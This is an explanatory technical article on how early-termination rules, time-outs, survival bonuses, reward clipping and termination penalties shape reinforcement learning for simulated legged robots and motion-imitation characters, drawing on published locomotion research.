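# Early-termination rules in simulated legged locomotion and motion imitation

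## Training a legged robot in simulated episodes

Engineers commonly use reinforcement learning to train walking robots and physically simulated characters in computer animation. A neural network called the policy maps what the robot senses to motor commands. The policy tries out movements in a physics simulator, a reward function scores them at every moment, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring movements more likely. Training runs in episodes, each a simulated run from a starting state to a reset. Some episodes end in a time-out when they reach a preset time limit. Others stop sooner because the robot has fallen, touched the ground with its trunk or strayed too far from a motion it should copy. This is called early termination, and no reward is counted after it.

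An early-termination rule takes a line or two of code, but it changes what the policy is rewarded for and which situations it encounters in training.

### One training cycle

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once on a single graphics processor (GPU). They released the code as legged_gym.

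Fifty times per simulated second, each copy's policy receives the velocities of the base (the robot's trunk), the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous action and 108 height measurements of the surrounding ground. It outputs a target angle for every joint, and a simple low-level controller turns those targets into torques. The simulator then advances the physics in four steps of 0.005 seconds, and the code computes a reward. After 24 of these rounds, just under half a second of simulated time, the code pauses the simulation and updates the policy using the 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 samples collected. Rudin and colleagues repeated this 1,500 times in under 20 minutes. That works out to about 147 million steps, or 34 days of robot time, split across the copies at 12 minutes each.

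The learning step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as one of the most popular algorithms of its kind. For each recorded action, PPO estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, then makes the better-than-expected actions more likely and the others less likely. The expected outcome comes from a second network, the critic, which learns from the same data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

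Resets happen independently of these updates. The time limit in legged_gym is 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so a full episode spans about 42 updates. When one copy of the robot crashes or reaches its time limit, the code resets only that copy. At reset, a robot that has walked off its eight-metre tile of terrain moves to a harder one, and a robot that has covered less than half the distance its command required moves to an easier one.

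### Return, value and the two-second horizon

Training maximises the return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state if the robot keeps following its current policy. The critic estimates V.

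Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. A robot that collects a reward of 1 on every step forever then has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the same as from 100 undiscounted steps. At 50 steps a second, this gives the policy an effective horizon of about two seconds. A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, to 37% at two seconds, 8% at five seconds, and less than 1% at ten seconds.

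How much time a discount factor's horizon covers depends on how often the policy acts. In *Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion Skills Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Berseth and van de Panne (2016) used γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten actions. Their simulated dog chose one action per leap, so its horizon was about ten leaps. The same γ would give a much shorter horizon if the policy acted many times per leap.

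### Why a time-out is not a failure

The critic does not wait to see how an episode turns out. It learns from its own predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. After each step the code computes a target,

y = r + γ · I · V(next),

and nudges the estimate for the current state towards it. V(next) is the critic's estimate for the state that follows. The switch I is 1 on ordinary steps. After a failure it is 0, because the rule allows no further reward and the last reward is all there is. After a time-out I stays at 1. The robot was still on its feet and could have walked on, so the critic's guess stands in for the part of the future that nobody simulated.

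If the code also sets I to 0 at time-outs, the critic undervalues a good walk. The robot that collects 1 per step and never falls has a true value of 100, and on ordinary steps the target is correct: 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. On the last step before the time limit, the target drops to 1, as though the robot had crashed. The robot may have held the same posture hundreds of times before in mid-stride, so a critic that does not receive the elapsed time as input has to average the two targets. Its estimate settles near 91 when episodes last 1,000 steps and at about 75 when they last 300.

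In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analyzed this problem and tested the fix, bootstrapping at time-outs, on Hopper, a one-legged benchmark robot. A policy trained this way on only 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also tried treating the time limit as a real end to the task and giving the policy the time remaining. Hopper then learned to throw itself forward just before the limit and fall afterwards. That makes sense if nothing after the limit counts, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep going.

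The distinction between falls and time-outs mattered for Rudin and colleagues because of how they set up training. Their critic predicts an endless sum of rewards. It can learn to predict a fall from the robot's state, but it cannot predict a time-out, because the robot's inputs do not include the episode time. After reviewing other PPO implementations, they concluded that many avoid this problem by assuming that episodes never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch. Neither assumption holds with 24 steps per batch and 1,000 per episode, so legged_gym marks time-outs separately and adds the critic's prediction to the reward on that step. This raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough terrain, though robots could learn to walk without it.

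Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that the trick also brought significant gains with TD3, a different algorithm from PPO, especially for the two benchmark bodies that reached the time limit most easily. They noted that authors often overlook the trick or leave it undocumented.

Software used to make this mistake easy, because OpenAI's Gym, the common interface between simulators and learning code, reported the end of an episode through a single "done" signal. According to *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, the interface has returned two signals since version 0.26, one for termination and one for "truncation", meaning a time-out or other outside interruption. The GPU frameworks also separate the two. Isaac Lab's *Source code for omni.isaac.lab.managers.termination_manager* stores them in separate buffers, and mjlab's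 *Terminations* describes a setting that marks a condition as a truncation. The programmer chooses this setting for each condition, and so decides which events count as failures.

### Walking to a command and copying a motion

Most of the work covered here uses one of two kinds of task. In the first, velocity-command walking, the robot receives a target speed and direction and must match them over varied ground. The main reward term in legged_gym is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the difference between commanded and actual horizontal velocity in metres per second. Perfect tracking gives 1, an error of 0.5 m/s gives 0.37, and standing still under a command of 1 m/s gives 0.02. A similar term covers turning. Smaller penalties discourage bouncing, jerky joint motion, high torques and collisions at the knees and shanks, while contact with the base counts as a crash and triggers a reset. The reward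 does not prescribe a gait, but Rudin and colleagues report that the policies always settled on a trot, though often with oddities such as a dragging leg until the researchers tuned the reward weights.

Motion imitation gives the policy a reference motion instead, a recorded or hand-animated clip that it should reproduce under real physics. The model for much of this work is Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, who taught simulated characters to run, kick and do backflips. Their imitation reward compares the character with the reference pose at the same moment:

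r = 0.65 · pose + 0.10 · velocity + 0.15 · hands and feet + 0.10 · centre of mass

Each term has the form exp(−k × squared error), with its own constant k, so it equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. For hands and feet, k is 40, with distances in metres. One hand 16 cm out of place cuts that term to about 0.36 and the whole reward from 1 to 0.90. The imitation reward never goes below zero. If the character also has a task, such as hitting a target, a weighted task reward is added.

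An imitation episode can also end because the clip does. The backflip clip lasts 1.75 seconds, whereas cyclic motions such as walking repeat until a 20-second limit. DeepMimic's networks receive a phase variable that gives the position within the clip, so the critic's input indicates when a backflip is about to end. This is closer to Pardo and colleagues' setup, in which the policy receives the time as input, than to a legged_gym time-out.

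The point at which an episode starts also affects learning. If every attempt at a backflip begins with the character standing, it has to learn the jump before it can practice the landing. Until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying put, so training tends to discourage the jump. Peng and colleagues addressed this with reference state initialization (RSI), which starts each episode at a randomly chosen moment of the reference motion, sometimes in mid-air and half rotated. The character then experiences the rewarding parts of the flip long before it could reach them unaided. They found both RSI and early termination critical for highly dynamic skills.

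Without a reference motion to supply good starting states, training can use random ones, but these make the task harder. Reda and colleagues trained a policy for Walker2D, a two-legged benchmark body, from nearly identical starting poses, and it scored 2,459. The same policy scored 10 when its joints could start anywhere in their range. A policy trained on those wider starts scored 585, which was much more robust but still far below the score on the easier task.

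### From a passing remark to standard equipment

The two early rules that DeepMimic cites both date from 2016. Peng and colleagues simulated a planar dog and a planar raptor bounding over gaps and walls, and defined a fall as any part of the trunk touching the ground for an extended time. A fall earned zero reward for that stride, and the program then reset the character to a default state on fresh terrain. In *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) let their humanoid's episodes last up to 300 steps but stopped them if it sank below a height of 0.9 m. They paired this rule with a constant reward for staying alive. They describe no fall rule for their snake and quadruped, and note that those bodies, unlike the humanoid, are passively stable.

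*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) gave an early sign that the choice of termination rule mattered. It tried two rules for a humanoid, one based on the distance from head to feet and the other on the distance from head to ground. It reports that learning results tended to be sensitive to the termination condition, as well as to the algorithm, exploration strategy, reward and initial weights. This observation about the humanoid does not measure the termination rule's effect.

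Peng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that fall rules were common, but that papers often mentioned them only in passing and nobody had properly evaluated their effect on performance.

After 2021, GPU-parallel training made it practical to simulate thousands of robots at once, and fall detection became an ordinary part of the set-up. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), which uses a legged robot with an arm, ends an episode after 20 seconds or when the body touches the ground, as legged_gym does. The humanoid tracker in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) stops an episode after a fall, when a hand or foot strays too far from its reference height, or at the end of the clip. The mjlab framework has built-in checks for excessive tilt, low body height and numerical instability in the simulation.

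## Which events end an episode

A physics simulator computes positions, angles and contact forces but has no built-in definition of a fall, so the programmer decides which values mean that the robot has failed. Training code usually runs several tests after every control step and resets the robot as soon as one of them detects a failure, so each added test narrows the range of states the robot can reach. A badly chosen test can stop a robot that would have recovered, or leave one running long after it has fallen.

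### Contact with the trunk

In legged_gym, only contact with the base ends an episode. If a knee or shank makes contact, or a foot hits a vertical surface such as the front of a stair, the robot only receives a penalty.

This suits the training terrain, where steps and obstacles grow up to 20 cm high. Every ten seconds, Rudin and colleagues shove the robot, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis. A robot that stumbles after a shove may knock a shin against a step and stay upright. If that knock ended the episode, the policy would get no training on the rest of the recovery. The base of a four-legged robot is well above flat ground, so it normally touches it only when the legs have failed to support it.

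In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to the Unitree G1, a humanoid that they trained to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using a depth camera. An episode ends when the contact force on the torso exceeds 1.0 newton, roughly the weight of a 100-gram object. Almost any torso contact therefore ends the episode, whether the robot brushes a wall or lands flat on its chest. A 30 kg humanoid lying on its chest could press on the ground with up to about 300 newtons, so a much higher limit would still detect most falls. The strict limit fits the task because Zhu and colleagues study movement that uses only the legs and explicitly exclude vaulting and climbing.

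A trunk-contact test also responds late, since the trunk has to reach the ground first, and it does not detect a humanoid that has fallen onto its hands and knees with its torso off the ground.

Contact between the robot's own parts can also end an episode, depending on the simulator. If the torso's force reading includes self-collisions, an arm that swings against the chest with more than 1 N counts as a fall, but if the simulator does not compute self-collisions, the arm passes through the chest. In *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a human body driven by 416 muscles and compute collisions among all its parts to stop them from passing through each other. These collisions do not end an episode, because the termination limits apply only to the body's pose and position.

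### Tilt and height

An episode can end before the robot hits the ground if the robot tilts too far or drops too low. Tilt is the angle between the robot's own vertical axis and the direction of gravity. Zhu and colleagues end an episode when tilt exceeds 1.0 radian (57 degrees) or when the root, the body part the simulator uses to measure the robot's overall position, drops below 0.5 m.

A simplified fall shows how the three limits interact. Suppose the root is the pelvis, 0.75 m above flat ground, and the robot topples forward from near rest like a stiff pole with all its mass at the pelvis. The policy runs 50 times a second.

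| Forward lean | Pelvis height | Torso contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 rad (29°) | 0.66 m | no | The episode continues |
| 0.84 rad (48°) | 0.50 m | no | The height limit ends the episode |
| 1.00 rad (57°) | 0.41 m | no | The tilt limit would end it 0.05 s later |
| 1.57 rad (90°) | 0 m | yes | The contact limit would end it after another 0.13 s |

In this fall, the height test triggers about nine control steps before the contact test, but the order depends on how the robot falls. If the knees buckle under an upright trunk, the height limit ends the episode while the tilt is still near zero. If the robot trips and lands chest first on a platform, torso contact may occur before the robot reaches either the height or the tilt limit.

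The tilt test measures against gravity, not the ground, so walking on a slope can use up part of the allowed tilt. The steepest slopes in legged_gym rise at 25 degrees. A robot walking up one with its trunk parallel to the surface would already have used 25 of the 57 degrees that Zhu and colleagues allow, leaving 32 for a stumble. Their reward function also discourages smaller leans with a penalty of 3 × sin²(tilt), which is 0.69 at 0.5 rad and 2.12 at 1.0 rad, where the episode ends.

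Zhu and colleagues measure pelvis height from the environment origin, a fixed point assigned to each simulated robot, rather than from the ground under its feet. Their robot climbs platforms up to 32 cm high. If the origin is at floor level, a robot on the highest platform can sink until its pelvis is only 18 cm above the surface before the height test ends the episode. If the origin is on top of the platform and the robot steps down, its pelvis is only 43 cm above the origin, so the test ends the episode even though the robot is walking normally. The trained policy descended platforms in 100% of simulated trials, so the origins are presumably low enough to avoid the second problem. The tilt and contact tests would then have to detect most falls on high ground.

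*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* used two termination rules for humanoids. One ended the episode when the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 m, and the other when the head came within 1.1 m of the ground. The head-to-feet rule does not depend on the terrain, which is convenient on courses with gaps and hurdles, but it has to use vertical distance. When a humanoid lies at full stretch, its head is a whole body length from its feet, so a straight-line measurement would not detect the fall. The head-to-ground rule detects that fall easily, but it also limits how far the humanoid can crouch.

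The paper does not attribute any particular gait, score or learning speed to either rule. It reports large differences between humanoid runs with the same settings but different random seeds, so a few runs under each rule would not be enough to separate the rule's effect from that variation.

Even well-placed limits detect only the falls that the simulator produces. A policy trained to minimise effort often steps on the nearest edge of a stair or gap, and simplified contact physics lets the foot hold there. Zhu and colleagues compared policies trained with and without a penalty for stepping near edges. At a deep gap, the policy without the penalty had only 21% of its foot area on solid ground. It succeeded in 99.94% of simulated trials, but the real robot crossed in only 3 of 10 attempts. With the penalty, the supported area rose to 84% and the real robot crossed in 8 of 10. Ten attempts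 give only a rough estimate, but a fall test in that simulator could hardly have revealed the problem, since the robot almost never fell there.

Some reset conditions do not indicate failure. Zhu and colleagues also end an episode when the robot leaves the valid terrain, with a 2 m buffer for small deviations. A robot that walks off the edge of the map may still be walking well, so the code should mark this event as a truncation, like a time-out.

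### Distance from a reference motion

A motion-imitation policy can fail without falling, for example by standing still through a dance or waving an arm at the wrong moment. Tests of tilt and height would not detect these failures, so most imitation code measures tracking error, the distance between the robot's pose and the reference pose at the same moment, and ends the episode when the error grows too large.

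Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, trained a humanoid policy to follow a large collection of motions, most of them reconstructed from ordinary videos. In their main experiments an episode ends early if any of these conditions holds:

- The direction of gravity in the robot's frame differs from that in the reference by more than 0.8.
- The height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is wrong by more than 0.25 m.
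- The pelvis is more than 0.25 m from its reference position.

The 0.8 is the distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1 that start at the same point. If the angle between them is θ, the tips are 2 × sin(θ/2) apart, so 0.8 corresponds to 47 degrees. The rule limits only the difference in tilt between the robot and the reference, so a robot lying on the floor passes if the reference is lying there too, but a robot that stays upright while the reference bows deeply fails.

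However, turning a robot on the spot doesn't change its gravity reading, the heights of its limbs or the position of its pelvis. A robot that faced backwards throughout a clip could therefore satisfy all three limits, and only the reward could correct its heading.

For the pelvis, the situation is nearly the reverse. Chen and colleagues switched off the rewards for absolute root position and orientation, so horizontal drift reduces the reward little until it reaches 25 cm and the episode ends. The policy also doesn't receive the robot's horizontal position. It has to hold its course using joint readings, the robot's rate of turn, the direction of gravity and the target velocity. A steady speed error of 5 cm/s would produce 25 cm of drift in five seconds. The critic, which runs only during training, does receive the position error and can learn to predict these endings.

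The reward and the height limit overlap at the wrists. One reward term compares the positions of the torso, wrists and ankles with the reference, and a single wrist 25 cm out of place cuts that term from 1 to 0.29. If the error is vertical, the height limit also ends the episode at that distance. In a fast movement, a delay alone can cause this. A wrist that should rise at 2.5 m/s is 25 cm too low if it is 0.1 seconds late, even if the robot is balanced and making the right movement.

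Sometimes a policy cannot follow the reference motion because the reference itself is flawed. Motions extracted from video contain reconstruction errors, and a human movement resized for a robot may be physically impossible. *Embrace Collisions* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) shows a get-up motion whose reference floats above the ground during the lying phase and reaches the correct height only once the body stands. No policy can follow it exactly. A tight position limit would end every episode that started in the floating part, so the policy would practice standing up only in episodes that started later in the clip. Zhuang and Zhao therefore loosened the limit to 0.5 m.

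### Relative, averaged and lasting errors

A character's tracking error depends on the coordinate frame used to measure it. If a walking character matches the reference motion's poses perfectly but has drifted 30 cm to the left, every part of its body is 30 cm off in world coordinates, while the error relative to its own pelvis is zero.

Li and colleagues chose the relative measure for their muscle-driven character because they wanted to preserve the form of a movement rather than its exact path. They argue that a strict absolute limit would cut off biomechanically valid movement whenever position errors built up. Their code measures 17 body points relative to the pelvis and ends the episode if the average error exceeds a limit, which is 0.5 m in their main evaluation. On the training motions, the trained policy's average error was 2.3 cm relative to the pelvis and 12.2 cm in world coordinates.

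A relative test can miss a complete fall. A body that topples stiffly keeps its arms and legs in the right places relative to its trunk, so the error hardly changes if the measurement frame turns with the pelvis. Li and colleagues add a 0.5 m limit on pelvis error in world coordinates. This ends the episode once a fallen character's pelvis is far enough below the reference, but allows moderate drift.

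Because the test averages over 17 points, a hand that is one metre out of place raises the average by only 6 cm. The test therefore detects a collapse of the whole posture but not a single badly placed limb. The height test of Chen and colleagues uses the worst of its five body parts, so one late wrist is enough to trigger it.

How large the limit should be is partly an empirical question, and Li and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. They trained policies with termination thresholds of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 m for two billion steps each, then tested all of them on 108 unseen motions under the same evaluation limits:

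| Threshold in training | Motions completed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 66.1% |
| 0.5 m | 80.8% |
| 1 m | 90.1% |
| 10 m | 90.4% |

A 10 m threshold hardly ever applies to a character in a short clip of walking or turning, so the last row comes close to training without that limit. It did no worse than the 1 m threshold. The tighter thresholds gave higher and steadier returns for about the first 100 million steps, but the looser ones then overtook them. The policy trained at 0.25 m did not learn to make fast turns effectively in the time available. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of looser limits to the extra exploration they permit. These results concern everyday locomotion by a body with muscles, and two billion steps may not have been enough for the strict versions to catch up.

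For single acrobatic motions, they recommend tight limits instead, because loose ones let the policy skip the hard part of a clip. They tightened the pelvis limit to make the character leave the ground in a vertical jump. If the reference pelvis rises by less than 0.5 m, a character that never jumps stays within a 0.5 m limit throughout. It loses some imitation reward while the reference is in the air, but it avoids the risk of a bad landing.

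Another option is to end the episode only if the error lasts. *HDMI* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains humanoids to open doors and carry boxes by copying videos of people. It ends an episode when the position error of the robot or the object exceeds 0.5 m or the rotation error exceeds 1.2 rad (69 degrees). The paper lists a minimum of 25 steps beside each threshold, apparently meaning that the error has to persist for 25 control steps before the reset, which would be half a second at legged_gym's rate. A robot whose foot slips then has time to catch itself. But when the robot can't recover, the simulator still runs those extra steps, and the policy learns from them too.

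Weng and colleagues also treat losing an object as a failure. Their lost-contact condition combines a distance of 0.2 m from the intended contact point with a contact force of 1.0 N, again with a minimum of 25 steps. The hiking rule uses the same force value, but it ends the episode when the torso touches something, not when a hand or foot loses contact with something it should hold or push.

Removing both the contact condition and a reward for good contact left the final success rate unchanged on most of eight simulated tasks. The exceptions were tasks with flawed reference motions and tasks that required precise hand placement, such as pushing a box by its edge. Detailed comparisons on those tasks suggest that the reward mattered more than the condition. With an imperfect reference, a policy trained without the reward copied the flawed motion and failed to grasp the object.

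### Movements that a fixed rule excludes

Posture limits are harmless for walking, where the robot should stay upright, but they rule out other kinds of movement. A humanoid cannot practise getting up if lying on its back ends the episode, and a minimum height of 0.5 m stops it from crawling.

Zhuang and Zhao trained a G1 to get up from the ground, crawl and perform a breakdance move in which its hips, knees, elbows and hands all touch the floor. They point out that these positions count as failures under the rules of earlier humanoid research. They replaced the posture limits with limits on deviation from the target, set at 0.5 m for the position of the base and 1.0 rad for the joints, along with a limit on the base's rotation. A low position therefore no longer ends the episode when the target motion requires it.

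The tests also run less often. The policy receives a series of target poses, each with a time at which the robot should reach it, and the code checks the limits only at those times. Between targets the robot can move freely, for instance by putting a hand down for support, and a stumble does not end the episode if the robot still reaches the next target on time. The robot needed this freedom because many of the intermediate poses were not physically feasible for it. However, the rule does not discourage rough or wasteful movement between targets, so separate reward terms have to.

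The published description gives two quite different rotation limits, so anyone rebuilding the rule from the paper would have to choose between them. The text gives 1.0 rad (57 degrees), while the formula applies a threshold of 0.8 to sin(θ/2), which corresponds to 106 degrees. The formula's inequality sign is also reversed, probably because of a misprint, so as written it would end the episode for small errors instead of large ones.

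Removing a termination rule that forbids a movement helps only if the training data contains enough examples of that movement. Zhuang and Zhao allowed their robot to lie down. They trained one policy on AMASS, a large collection of human motion recordings in which people mostly stand, and another on a small selection of ground movements. The robot got up from the floor in 1.45% of simulated trials with the first policy and 94.30% with the second. With the AMASS policy, it went no lower than a squat when it should have crawled, and did not put its hands on the ground.

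Contact rules can also exclude useful movements in four-legged robots. Sleiman, Mittal and Hutter (2024), in *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-Contact Loco-Manipulation*, trained an ANYmal with an arm to pass through spring-loaded doors and to open and close a dishwasher. The robot moves these objects with both its feet and its arm. The legged_gym reward would penalise this because it counts a foot pressed against a vertical surface, such as a door, as a collision. The episode would continue, since only base contact ends it, but the penalty would discourage a movement that the task requires.

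Comparing the robot with a reference at a fixed moment also rules out taking extra time. If a door handle slips out of the gripper, the robot has to go back and grasp it again, but the reference carries on through the doorway, so the tracking error grows even though going back is the right thing to do. Sleiman and colleagues addressed this by making the reference's clock slow down as the robot or the object falls behind, almost stop when the error is large, and speed up again as tracking improves. The policy can also adjust the clock, and even run it backwards to repeat a grasp.

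In a simulated comparison using 4,096 trials with varied doors and random pushes, the robot completed the door-pulling task in 15% of trials with a constant-speed clock and 96% with the adjustable clock. Removing the policy's control over the clock lowered success only to 95%, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting the reference motion pause.

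## What a robot loses when an episode ends

When a failure test ends an episode, the training code counts all later reward as zero. A robot that was doing well therefore loses a lot of reward. But if penalties would have outweighed rewards for the rest of the episode, ending it early raises the robot's total, and the policy can learn to fall on purpose.

### The implied penalty

A failure removes the term γV(next), the discounted value of the next state, from the critic's target. That loss is the penalty that the rule adds:

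implied penalty = −γ · V(next)

Early termination therefore has the same effect on the return as continuing the episode and adding this extra reward on the step where the robot failed. The extra reward doesn't appear in the reward function, and its size depends on the policy.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. It stumbles and tilts past the limit, but would have recovered and kept walking. The state it would have continued from has a value of 100, so ending the episode forfeits 100, or 99 after discounting by one step. That state's value would be 20 with γ = 0.95 and 200 with γ = 0.995. A programmer who adjusts the discount factor to make learning more stable therefore also changes how much reward the robot loses when it falls.

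A robot loses more from early termination as it improves. A robot early in training that earns a reward of 0.3 per step and usually falls within 50 steps has a value of about 12, so it loses far less when an episode ends early than the robot that walks indefinitely.

After a real fall, the robot would have continued from the ground if the episode hadn't ended. If it can't get up and earns no reward there, V(next) is zero and the rule leaves the return unchanged. The robot still loses 100 compared with walking on, but because of the fall, not the rule. If it could get up within two seconds and then earn 1 per step again, the state on the ground would be worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 = 37. Without the rule, the fall would lower the return by 63. The rule removes the other 37, so the robot gains nothing from being able to get up.

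Lying down can also earn reward. The main terms in legged_gym give up to 1 for matching the commanded velocity and up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turn. A robot that lies still, facing the right way, under a command to walk at 1 m/s gets only 0.02 for velocity but the full 0.5 for turning, about a third of the maximum. Rudin and colleagues multiply these weights by the time step, 0.02 s, which makes perfect tracking worth 3 over the discounted future and lying still worth about 1. Their base-contact rule ends the episode, so the robot loses that 1. None of their nine reward terms covers termination, so the lost future reward is the only penalty for a crash.

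### When falling pays

If the robot earns −0.1 per step, because penalties for effort and jerky movement exceed its reward for walking, continuing forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. Ending the episode replaces −10 with 0, a gain of 10, so the policy does best by falling at once unless it can find a movement with a better reward.

A robot that falls on step n gets a return of −10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), so falling sooner gives a higher return. A fall after half a second (25 steps) gives −2.2, while a fall after two seconds gives −6.3.

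A reward function that favours good walking can still produce this incentive early in training, when the policy walks badly. An untrained ANYmal might shake its legs on the spot under the same 1 m/s command. If its twelve joints each turn at 7 rad/s, the legged_gym penalty on joint speed is 12 × 7² × 0.001 = 0.59, more than the 0.52 that the robot earns for facing the right way. Penalties for acceleration, torque and bouncing push the total further below zero. Walking well would earn much more than falling, but the policy hasn't learned to walk well yet, and falling sooner already improves its return.

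DeepMimic's imitation reward gives the character no incentive to end an episode early, because it can't go below zero. Ending early either lowers the character's return or, if the remaining rewards would all have been zero, leaves it unchanged. Walking rewards usually include penalties that can outweigh the positive terms, so training with them requires some protection against deliberate falls.

### Paying the robot to stay up

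A survival bonus adds a constant b to the reward on every step before the robot fails. In the example above, any b over 0.1 makes the total positive and removes the incentive to fall.

In a task that never ended, such a constant would make no difference. Every policy would gain b/(1 − γ), and their ranking would stay the same. Early termination makes the constant matter because a robot that falls stops collecting it. If the robot fails on step n, the bonuses up to then add

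b/(1 − γ) − γⁿ⁻¹ · b/(1 − γ)

to its return. The first part is the same for every policy. The second is a one-off penalty of b/(1 − γ) on the step where the robot fails, discounted like any other reward. So at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step changes the ranking of policies exactly as a termination penalty of 100 would.

Reda and colleagues tested three sizes of survival bonus on Walker2D. The rest of the reward increases with forward speed and includes penalties for motor effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. They trained with TD3 at γ = 0.99 and ran each setting ten times. They left the bonus out when testing the policies, so a policy could not score well merely by surviving.

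| Survival bonus per step | Equivalent penalty for a fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The character falls forward |
| 1 | 100 | Clearly the highest test score |
| 5 | 500 | The character balances but never steps forward |

Without a bonus, falling forward earns reward because the body moves forward on the way down. A steady walk would earn more, but Reda and colleagues found that a basic gait became too difficult to discover. The Walker2D policy therefore gets stuck on a poor solution, whereas in the −0.1 example falling is the best policy.

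With a bonus of 5, standing still is probably the same kind of trap. With the default bonus of 1, Walker2D scored 2,459 in the standard environment, where episodes last at most 1,000 steps. If most episodes ran to the limit, it received about 2.5 per step, including about 1.5 for walking. With a bonus of 5, a robot that walked reliably would receive about 6.5 per step, and one that stood still about 5. Walking would still earn more, but only by 30%, and each failed attempt to learn it would lose the bonuses the robot could have collected by standing.

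Testing three values on one simple body isn't enough to find the best bonus, and a value of 1 has no special meaning outside this reward function. Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms and more realistic bodies may respond differently. But they also cite earlier reports of survival bonuses trapping certain algorithms in poor solutions, so the problem isn't limited to their experiment.

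The form of a policy's output affects how easily it learns to stand still and collect the bonus. Walker2D normally receives motor torques, and holding a pose with torques takes constant correction. When Reda and colleagues had the policy output target joint angles instead, as legged_gym does, a single fixed set of angles was enough to keep a body standing. The problem was worse for Walker2D than for the other bodies. The researchers avoided it by first training from a wider range of starting poses, for 180,000 steps, and returning to the normal start once the policy had learned a basic gait.

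### Clipping the total at zero

Some training code prevents a negative total reward for a step. LeggedGym-Ex, which appears to be an extension of legged_gym, adds up all the reward terms for a step and replaces a negative total with zero if the setting only_positive_rewards is on, according to its *Developing Custom Reward Functions*. Its *legged robot config* lists the setting as on by default.

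Clipping sets negative total rewards to zero, so no state can have a negative value and ending an episode can never increase the return. The robot that received −0.1 per step now receives 0, and falling leaves its return unchanged. It still has no reason to stay up, but once some movement produces a positive total reward, the robot can increase its return by surviving long enough to repeat that movement.

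The drawback of clipping is that every step with a negative total gets the same reward. If the positive terms on a step add up to 0.5, the clipped reward is 0 whether the penalties add up to 0.6 or 6. A policy whose steps all fall in this range earns no more reward when it cuts its penalties by 90%. It has to reach a positive total by chance before the penalties can affect what it learns.

Clipping can also favor violent movement. In legged_gym, the two tracking terms add at most 0.03 to the reward per step. If a robot receiving that maximum slams a foot down and incurs a penalty of 1 on a single step, clipping raises that step's reward to zero, so the robot loses only 0.03. If it incurs the same penalty over 50 steps, at 0.02 each, every step's reward stays positive and the robot loses the full 1. The single jolt therefore reduces the total reward by about a thirtieth as much, although without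 clipping the two would reduce it equally. On hardware, the jolt may well be more harmful.

Training logs can hide the effect. The LeggedGym-Ex code records each term's running total before it clips the sum. The logged terms may therefore add up to a large negative number even though the policy has been training on zeros.

Clipping also weakens an explicit penalty for falling if the code adds the penalty before it clips. With a termination penalty of −4, a step that would otherwise earn 0.03 comes to −3.97, which clipping raises to 0, so the robot loses only 0.03. If the code adds the penalty after clipping, the robot loses the full 4. Two projects with identical reward settings can therefore punish falls very differently if one adds the penalty before clipping and the other adds it after.

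### Putting a price on the fall

A termination penalty P is subtracted from the reward on the step where the robot fails. It adds to the implied penalty, so the robot loses a total of γV(next) + P when the episode ends.

For the robot that earns −0.1 per step, a fall on step n now gives a return of

−10 + γⁿ⁻¹ · (9.9 − P)

If the penalty P is below 9.9, the bracket is positive and the robot does best to fall immediately. If P is above 9.9, it does best to postpone the fall for as long as possible. With a penalty of 5, the robot would therefore still fall on purpose, even though 5 is large compared with a reward of −0.1.

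Isaac Lab's settings for the H1, a humanoid built by Unitree, show how large these penalties can be. The settings, reproduced in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, give termination a weight of −200 and each of two tracking terms, one for velocity and one for turning, a weight of 1. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the termination function equals 1 when an episode ends for any reason except a time-out, and 0 otherwise. Each tracking term is an exponential that can't exceed 1.

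The penalty of 200 applies once, while the robot can earn tracking rewards on every step. Perfect tracking earns 2 per step, which at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 adds up to 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The penalty therefore equals the largest discounted sum of future tracking rewards the robot could collect.

The numbers may be smaller inside the simulator. Some frameworks multiply every reward by the step length, and mjlab's *Rewards* describes this as that framework's default. If the H1 code does the same with steps of 0.02 s, the penalty shrinks to −4, and perfect tracking earns 0.04 per step, which also adds up to 4. Scaling shrinks both sides equally, so the comparison still holds, but it does depend on γ. At γ = 0.995, the tracking rewards would add up to twice the penalty.

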